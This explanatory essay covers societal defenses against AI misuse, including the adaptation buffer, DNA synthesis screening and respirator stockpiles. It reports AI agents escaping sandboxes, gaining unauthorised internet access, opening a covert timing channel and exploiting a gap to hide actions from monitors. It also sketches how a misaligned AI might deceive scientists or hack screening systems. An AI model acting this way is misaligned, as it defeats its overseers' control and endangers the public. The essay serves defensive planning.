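# Building societal defenses when the leading AI developer will not restrain itself

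## What it means to defend society instead of the AI model

Societal defense against AI, or hardening, consists of measures outside an AI model that make an attack less likely to succeed or less damaging. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals can stock respirators, software maintainers can fix flaws before attackers find them, and cities can rehearse restarting their power grids. They can do this without permission from the company that built the model.

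Most work on AI safety focuses on the model. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and receive, or limit who gets access. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls these capability-modifying interventions and contrasts them with adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from an AI capability once it exists and has spread. The paper compares this to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others protect people from the warming that happens anyway.

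Adaptation matters most when the developer will not do its part. Society should plan for a reckless developer, meaning a leading AI company that has no serious safety staff and will not voluntarily slow down, add safeguards or share warnings.

### What a reckless developer takes away

The most obvious loss is the safeguards in the model, which are already imperfect. Bernardi and colleagues point out that users can get past a model's refusals with cleverly written prompts, that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards once they have the model's parameters, and that thieves could steal those parameters. Even so, getting past safeguards takes time and skill. Without them, every user gets the model's full uplift, which is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

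Defenders also lose the head start that a careful developer can give them by sharing a new model with software maintainers or vaccine researchers before the public gets it, so that they find the weak points first. They need the time because large institutions change slowly. A critic of open releases argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

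Defending society also includes warning people about threats and helping them after an incident. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security flaw in the data compression tool Brotli, which is used by popular web software such as Node.js. Attackers could have exploited the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI found the flaw while its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were testing the company's defenses, and updated versions of Brotli have since been released. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A reckless developer would have made neither disclosure, leaving the organisations to work out for themselves what had happened.

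### How far the premise holds at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, fits the description of a developer that will not restrain itself. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months.

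OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with no connection to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. A company without safety staff would not have run this test. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models found ways out of the virtual machines that isolate agents from their host computers, and a covert channel that let agents communicate by timing how long a processor took to load data.

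The change of tone went beyond OpenAI. On September 12, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The Chinese business outlet Yicai also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (*两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026).

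It is unclear how firmly any of this binds the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, which Semafor covered that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later it delayed a model anyway, so the delay reflects the judgment of its present leaders and is little guide to what their successors would do.

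The delay is also partial. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that only a law can ensure that all companies comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai, and a company in a tighter race might refuse to pause. Outside checks are incomplete too. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

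So the premise that the leading developer will not restrain itself doesn't hold for these two companies today. A change of leadership, a lost lead or a new competitor could make it true of some leading company fairly quickly, and most of the defenses below take longer to build than a company takes to change its policy.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues start from five steps by which AI can lead to harm. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, this causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows, which they call the impact. Changes to the model or its release act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the last three, through avoidance, defense and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defense makes the initial harm less likely once someone has tried, and remedy limits the damage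 once the attempt has worked.

One of their examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, in which a small group uses an AI system to find and exploit flaws in the computers that run an electrical grid. If the attack works, the initial harm is that part of the grid goes down. The impact is the deaths in hospitals, economic losses, and perhaps conflict between states that follow.

To avoid such attacks, governments can agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and they can get better at spotting intruders before they act. To defend themselves, grid operators can use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities, and they can share what they learn about attacks. The remedies are mostly conventional and include backup power for hospitals, compensation for losses, and drills for restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues offer the list as an aid to brainstorming and make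 no claim about the merits of individual measures.

Since AI capabilities keep changing, nobody can draw up such a list once and leave it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them, including their cost and their effect on beneficial uses.
3. Put the chosen responses into practice and measure whether they work.

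The results of the third step feed back into the first. A reckless developer damages the first step, because much of the information about new risks comes from developers. They know which large training runs they plan, what their pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities found, how customers use the model and which incidents have occurred. Without that information, outsiders have to test the model after its release or infer its abilities from those of rival models. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a company widens access gradually so that society has time to adjust. A developer that will not restrain itself will not follow that advice.

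Societies have reduced the harm from older technologies, but slowly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that presents the same framework for a general audience, uses the example of road deaths. They began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, after carmakers added seatbelts and airbags, governments enforced speed limits, and drink-driving became less acceptable. Cars had been common for half a century by then. Bernardi and colleagues note that society also took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its harm.

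Societal defenses against AI have very little track record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines resilience broadly as a society's ability to resist harm from AI, keep working while the harm lasts, recover afterwards and adapt so that the next shock does less damage. It describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested". For example, protocols for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage.

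The measures that Bengio and colleagues list for biological and cyber attacks, such as stockpiles of medicines and offline backups, come from experience with dangers that did not involve AI. A respirator filters a virus the same way no matter who designed the virus, so the evidence for respirators still applies fairly well. Past evidence applies less well to measures that depend on how fast or how often attackers act, since AI may change both.

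Two further complications in their review apply to nearly every defense. The first is that systems depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports resumed operations relatively quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. The second is that some defensive tools also help attackers. Software that finds vulnerabilities can be used to patch them or to exploit them, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know which side gains more.

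### The adaptation buffer

If adaptation takes years, the amount of warning matters a lot. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the available time an adaptation buffer. It starts when a model first has a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely accessible. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

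Toner's argument is about costs. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Anyone who wants to keep a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known virus, out of the wrong hands must therefore police smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. She concludes that a permanent ban on access would be invasive and ineffective, and that governments should use any delay to build defenses.

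She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay wide access, as already happens when they keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow later. Researchers can also forecast a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

Normally the buffer ends when an open-weight model catches up. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such a model, so no company can monitor its use or withdraw it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It based the estimate on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability, on which the gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

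An average over many abilities is a poor guide to when one particular dangerous ability will spread, because the lag varies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured four to seven months for a model from June 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier ones. Even ten months would not be long enough for a hospital network to replace its old software.

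All of these estimates assume that the leading company does not itself hand out the capability. In symbols:

buffer = date of wide access − date of the first capable model

Suppose a careful company finishes a model in January that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. It tests the model, warns the health authorities and releases it with safeguards. When an open-weight model reaches the same level in May, the authorities have had four months to prepare. If a reckless developer instead finishes the model in January and releases it the same day without safeguards, the buffer between the first capable model and wide access is zero. If that developer uses the model privately and releases it in March, the formula gives a buffer of two months, but defenders can't use that time because they don't know the model exists.

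If the model runs only on the company's servers, a government could still order the company to restrict it, but no order can recall the parameters once they are public.

Defenders still get some warning. Researchers can extrapolate from published trends, and a more careful rival with a model almost as good can test it and tell defenders what to expect. But when the leading developer will not restrain itself, defenders can't wait for someone to demonstrate a danger before they prepare. They have to build against capabilities that no public model has yet shown. Toner is not confident even in the ordinary case. She writes that she does not like humanity's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

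### Expected harm, and two kinds of attacker

A simple formula shows where a defense can help:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The three factors correspond to the three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defense lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy reduces the harm when one does. This table uses invented figures to illustrate the arithmetic, not to estimate real risk.

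| Illustrative case | Attempts | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 1% | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| AI raises the chance of success | 20 | 5% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| One defense cuts success by 60% | 20 | 2% | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| A second defense also halves the harm | 20 | 2% | 50,000 | 20,000 |

Two imperfect defenses are enough to cancel a fivefold increase in the attackers' success rate, because the defenses' effects multiply. No single measure therefore has to be perfect, which is the main reason for optimism about hardening.

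Attacks still succeed more often in the last row than in the first, though each kills fewer people. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is about 18% in the first row and 33% in the last. The example also holds the number of attempts fixed at 20, but more people may try if an AI model makes an attack easier, and 40 attempts would bring the expected deaths back up to 40,000.

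Another, more important assumption in the table is that the attacker takes the route that the defenses cover. Suppose that a different route, which neither defense covers, offers a 4% chance of success and would cause 100,000 deaths. An attacker who can use either route will switch to this one once the defenses cut the first route's chance of success to 2%. Expected deaths are then 20 × 4% × 100,000, or 80,000, so the two defenses remove one fifth of the harm rather than the four fifths they seemed to remove.

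How badly this assumption fails depends on who is attacking. In cases of misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Such people look for gaps, but they have limited time, money and skill. Someone who has spent a year learning to grow one virus cannot easily switch to attacking the power grid. Many can also be deterred, and Bernardi and colleagues list a credible threat of punishment as one way to avoid harmful use. A defense on the most likely route therefore keeps much of its value against these attackers.

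A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, so it could cause harm even if nobody wants it to. If such a system were very capable, it could compare many routes, try several at once and pick the one with the weakest defenses. It might also copy itself, leaving no obvious limit on the number of attempts, and the threat of prison would not deter it. The harm from each success is also harder to bound, since one success might give the system enough control to prevent any recovery. Defenses that cover every route, or the few steps that every route shares, would hold up better than defenses that block one route.

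The literature on adaptation mostly does not address this attacker. Toner says that her argument does not cover AI takeover, and that she is much less hopeful that adaptation would help there. Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control, but they mean companies, governments and armies gradually handing important decisions to AI. Their suggestions include limits on automation, human approval for high-stakes decisions and powers to remove a harmful AI decision-maker. These measures can work while people still have the power to overrule the AI, but a system that was actively evading control would try to take that power away.

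A good result against one kind of attacker therefore doesn't show that a defense works against the other. Each defense needs to be assessed separately against a person using a capable model without safeguards and against a misaligned system looking for a way around the defense.

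## Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening means checking orders of synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Laboratories routinely buy this material to develop drugs and study disease, but it can also let someone make a virus without a sample. Researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to that experiment, after which private companies took the first steps against misuse.

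An AI model can give someone instructions for making a biological weapon, but it can't supply the physical materials. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, identifies safeguards in AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points on the way to an AI-assisted biological weapon. If a reckless developer removes the safeguards from its models, DNA companies can still screen orders without its help.

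### How a company checks an order

A customer sends the company a text file with the sequence of DNA letters it wants, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. A company that screens does four things before shipping:

1. It checks the customer. Staff confirm who is ordering, whether the institution is legitimate, and whether the stated research purpose makes sense.
2. It compares the sequence with known threats. Software searches databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins for anything similar. It compares both the DNA letters and the protein they encode, since different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein.
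3. A specialist reviews any match. Many matches turn out to be harmless, for instance because a dangerous microbe shares a gene with its safe relatives.
4. The company fills the order, asks the customer for more information, or refuses.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a 2026 review of these practices, explains that companies need both kinds of check because the risk depends on who orders the material and why, as well as on what it is. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but a company that checked only the sequence would have to either refuse the order or accept it from anyone.

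Screening software is cheap, and most of the cost of screening comes from skilled people reviewing flagged orders, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a policy paper that argues for uniform standards. A tool that raises many false alarms is therefore expensive to use even if it is free, and a company competing on price has a reason to screen less carefully. One research group has built a free automated system that also keeps customers' sequences private. Its paper, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, suggests that a free tool could persuade governments to regulate, since regulation would no longer put their own companies at a disadvantage.

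### Orders that nobody checks

Some companies don't screen orders, so a customer refused by one company can try another. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have no explicit duty to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, often because national policy does not yet address it.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. More than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers should still get their material cheaply and easily. Sentinel Bio also wants published information to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers might let an order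 through.

Suppose that 80% of companies screen orders and that 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order. An attacker who picks a company at random would be caught 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, but one who knows which companies don't screen could order from one of them and avoid screening altogether. Anyone could use an AI model without safeguards to find those companies. Only near-complete coverage removes this problem.

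Customers can also divide an order between several firms, so that no firm sees all of it. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* recommends a central system that looks for suspicious patterns across companies. Competitors would have to share information about their customers with each other, or at least with someone they all trust, which is one reason privacy-preserving screening tools matter.

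A third gap comes from benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Once a customer owns one, no outside company sees what it makes unless the machine runs a check. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* found in 2023 that manufacturers had not yet built screening into these machines. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience points to a 2023 American executive order that encourages manufacturers to screen buyers. That check happens only at the sale, so it doesn't cover later uses or later owners.

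### When AI redesigns a dangerous protein

Even a company that screens every order assumes that a dangerous sequence will resemble something in the database. AI tools for protein design make that assumption less reliable, because they can propose a protein whose sequence differs from that of a known dangerous protein but which folds into a similar shape, and so may do the same thing.

In 2023 Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker produced alternative sequences for the toxin ricin. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent the sequences to four DNA companies and virtually all of them passed screening.

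Wittmann then led a larger test, published in *Science* in October 2025. The team used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. They relied on computer predictions to judge which variants would probably still work. Thousands of variants went undetected, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), and a cross-industry group then wrote and deployed updates that improved detection.

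*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the updated tools worked when an order contained only pieces of a redesigned gene. It cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces of various lengths. Two of the four tools reliably detected sequences from pieces as short as 50 DNA letters, the length that American guidance recommends screening tools handle by October 2026. Of the other two, one missed dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

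Each tool's score is its Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both missed threats and false alarms. A score of 1 means every label is right, and 0 means the labels are no better than chance. For pieces of DNA 50 letters long, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8, so a DNA company's protection depends a good deal on which tool it buys.

This finding is limited because Wittmann and colleagues used only variants that at least three of the four screening tools had already caught at full length. The results show that the tools still work on pieces of sequences they can recognize, but do not cover the variants they had missed. More reassuringly, a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and differs enough to escape an updated screen.

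That could change as the design tools improve. Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by resemblance to become less effective, and they want software that predicts what a sequence does. As of July 2026, no such software was ready for companies to use. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 proposal for building it, argues that this is feasible because only a small fraction of possible proteins would do anything, and physics and chemistry limit which ones. It recommends starting with toxins, which are easier to recognize than the many ways a virus causes disease.

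The Microsoft team gave defenders an unusually long head start. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates the first technical report to October 2023, two years before the paper appeared in *Science*. Several people who work for DNA companies or make screening software helped write the paper. A reckless developer could release a much better design tool without warning defenders.

The developer could also refuse to label what its tools produce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* cites SynthID Bio, a major AI laboratory's watermarking method meant to strengthen synthesis screening, but a watermark helps only if the design tool's developer adds it.

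### What the law requires in late 2026

In the United States, federal rules mostly affect DNA companies indirectly, through their customers. The White House issued a screening framework in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework.

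The new policy has the same basic gap, because a company whose customers have no federal funding still has no general federal duty to screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the policy a workable system for federally funded science and urges Congress to cover everyone else.

Ram (2026) wrote on October 2, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, that a new technical standard would require companies to catch sequences with dangerous functions from October 13, whether or not they resembled anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance but had not yet issued it. Three months earlier, Wittmann and colleagues had found no deployable software for this kind of screening. Companies can list sequences already known to be dangerous, but they can't yet reliably recognize new ones.

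A bill before Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would close the gap for private customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require providers to screen both orders and customers, and would set up a place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test screening tools.

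Support for a binding rule is broad. Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for one in June 2026. The AI companies can easily ask for this, since other companies would have to do the screening. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed as well. A company that already pays for careful screening stands to gain from a rule that makes its cheaper competitors do the same.

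California is considering its own requirement, Assembly Bill 1864. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* welcomes the bill but warns that customers could easily route orders around a patchwork of state rules, and argues for a federal standard with audits and penalties.

The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which the European Parliament and the member states must adopt before it becomes law.

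American rules could still affect companies abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if foreign providers must screen orders to sell in the United States, many may adopt screening without a treaty. Providers that don't want American customers, such as those that sell only at home, would not have this incentive.

### How much could screening reduce the risk?

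Nobody has data on how many biological attacks screening has prevented, so the available numbers come from expert judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

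The institute then asked the experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus. Their median estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that the major economies legally require companies to screen orders and customers, that the most capable AI models have closed weights, and that the developers of those models install safeguards against prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

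AI thus adds 0.95 percentage points in this scenario, and the package removes 0.85 of them, or about 89%. But a reckless developer would not supply the model safeguards, and it might publish its model's weights. The 0.4% figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much protection screening alone would provide.

The package cuts the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a 68% reduction. If the model measures and the screening each cut the risk by a fixed proportion, and the two effects multiply, several splits between them would give that total. The splits in this table are rough illustrations, not forecasts.

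| Illustrative split | Cut from model measures | Cut from screening | Annual risk with screening alone | Share of the AI-related increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model measures do most of the work | 60% | 20% | 1.00% | 26% |
| Both do the same | 43% | 43% | 0.71% | 57% |
| Screening does most of the work | 20% | 60% | 0.50% | 79% |

Screening alone would help in every row, but the difference between 26% and 79% is large. The truth could also be worse than calculated, because the two kinds of protection support each other. A model without good safeguards might help a customer deceive a DNA company, so the same screening system may protect less well when the developer is reckless.

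The forecasters' record on AI is mixed. The experts thought the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already reached it.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead combined historical cases, expert judgment and a simple model. It estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI let an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study of attack planning also found significant effects. This event is narrower than the one in the institute's survey, but the estimated increase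 is still about half a percentage point, and both exercises suggest that AI assistance could seriously increase a small risk. The paper stressed that all these forecasts were highly uncertain.

### Can novices do the laboratory work?

Both forecasts depend on how much AI helps people with little training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

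The participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their three core tasks modeled steps in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. They received training only in the safety rules. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so in this respect they resembled what a reckless developer would offer.

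Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. With AI, more people managed to grow the cells (69% against 55%), and people generally got further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all five tasks in the study, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

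The effect was weak partly because the models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and laboratory supplies. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey hands-on skills better than text. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

The trial does not prove that AI gives novices little help. So few people in either group finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and later ones may make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

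The trial also didn't test screening, because the laboratory supplied all the materials and nobody had to get an order past a DNA company. Most people still failed, which shows that having the materials isn't enough. A real attacker would have to get the materials and then do the laboratory work, so screening adds to a barrier that was still high in 2025.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

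Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, thirty left it unchanged, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This revision was small given how wrong their predictions of the result had been, but the trial measured only one part of the danger, and the forecasts also covered laboratory accidents, which depend less on what novices can do with chatbots.

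The same people expected slow progress. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. There is some reason to doubt the 2030 forecast, because many experts had expected AI to reach its scores on virology tests much later than it did. However, the same kind of forecaster had overestimated what AI would do in the laboratory.

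As of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of novices had tested models from that year. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, reports a trial in which novices did biological tasks on a computer. Those who used AI did clearly better, and their advantage often grew as they spent longer on a task. Nearly 90% said the models' safeguards had not meaningfully hindered them from getting sensitive information. The best models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so some of the limits these trials measure come from the user. An attacker with better training, or an AI system that could direct the work itself, would not have the same limits.

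### An AI system as the customer

Screening works best against a person with limited money and skill, and a misaligned AI system might not have those limits. Screening would slow it down more if it still needed other people's companies and laboratories.

Customer checks verify that the buyer is a real scientist at a real institution with a plausible project. An AI system could pass these checks by persuading such a scientist to place an order, perhaps while posing as a collaborator. The company's software would still compare the sequence with known threats, which helps as long as the sequence resembles one in the database. A system that could also design a dangerous protein unlike any known one would defeat both checks.

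A capable AI system could also attack DNA companies. Screening software runs on ordinary computers, and an attacker who broke into them could change the result of a check or the record of an order. Against such an attack, the security of a company's network matters as much as the quality of its database. A mandatory screening law that required audits of only the database would leave an obvious way around screening.

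Screening offers even less protection if the AI system controls a laboratory. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes how AI agents may increasingly coordinate specialized biological software across a whole research project, including experimental planning and automated laboratory work. If such a laboratory had its own DNA synthesizer, the system could make DNA without placing an order for an outside company to screen.

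*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) recommends that contract laboratories and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, sequence every sample a customer sends and compare it with an up-to-date list of hazards, instead of relying on the customer's description. This would catch some attempts by an AI system that rents a laboratory, because people who don't work for the system would control the check. It would not help if the system ran its own laboratory.

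Screening could still give defenders time before the system has such a laboratory. Every order it places through someone else creates a record, and a refused order might alert investigators. Mandatory recordkeeping, requested along with screening in the June open letter, would make it easier to connect suspicious orders from different companies. But the 89% figure can't be used to estimate how much time defenders would gain, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human-caused epidemics. Once a pathogen is out, protection depends on other measures, such as respirators and clean air.

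## Masks, clean air and early detection of new pathogens

A pathogen-agnostic defense works even when nobody knows which germ is spreading. Respirators, air filters and germicidal lamps stop germs before people breathe them in, and genetic sequencing can reveal a new germ before doctors know what to test for.

*The four pillars*, an essay that sets out a plan against engineered pathogens, explains why such general protection is possible. Even an unusual pathogen has to enter a human body to do harm. To cause a catastrophe it also has to spread widely, which gives people a chance to detect it. The essay argues that a determined attacker would probably defeat the alternative of preparing a drug or vaccine for every known type of germ. It cites the Soviet weapons program, which worked on a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotics.

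War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that current AI tools can help people alter existing viruses but can't invent new ones, so defense should focus mainly on countering pandemics of viruses we already know. If that is right, conventional vaccines and drugs deserve a larger share of the funding. Respirators and clean air would help in either case, and they would protect people while scientists develop the vaccines and drugs.

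### Reusable respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a rubber or silicone mask that seals against the face and draws air through replaceable filters. The RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the United States stockpile enough of these respirators for its whole vital workforce, the people who keep services such as power, water and hospitals running.

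The protection factor of a mask is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 100, the wearer inhales 1% of the particles. *The four pillars* gives these approximate figures:

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 |
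| Powered respirator with a fan | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |
| Suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 |

An elastomeric mask costs more to buy than an N95 but lasts much longer. Over six months, it costs $0.10 to $0.50 per person per day, about the same as disposable N95s. Each mask lets through 1% of particles, so if two people wear masks that also filter exhaled air, only 0.01% of the particles one person exhales reach the other. Patel and colleagues therefore specify masks with filtered exhalation.

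These factors apply only while people wear the masks. Suppose a worker takes hers off for 10% of the time she spends in contaminated air. She inhales 10% of the germs she would have inhaled without a mask during those breaks, and another 0.9% through the mask, so her protection falls from 100-fold to about ninefold. Workers therefore need clean places to eat and sleep as well as masks. They also need to be motivated to keep the masks on, and *The four pillars* predicts that they will be if infection means certain death. Patel and colleagues also assume a near-best-case response to a near-worst-case pathogen, in which officials act quickly and most of the public complies, so their study shows what the equipment could do if people used it well.

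Two US federal departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, according to *The four pillars*. The essay estimates that there are between 12 and 45 million vital workers, and proposes stockpiling 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. At the pace of 2023 and 2024, buying the other 27 million would take about 20 years.

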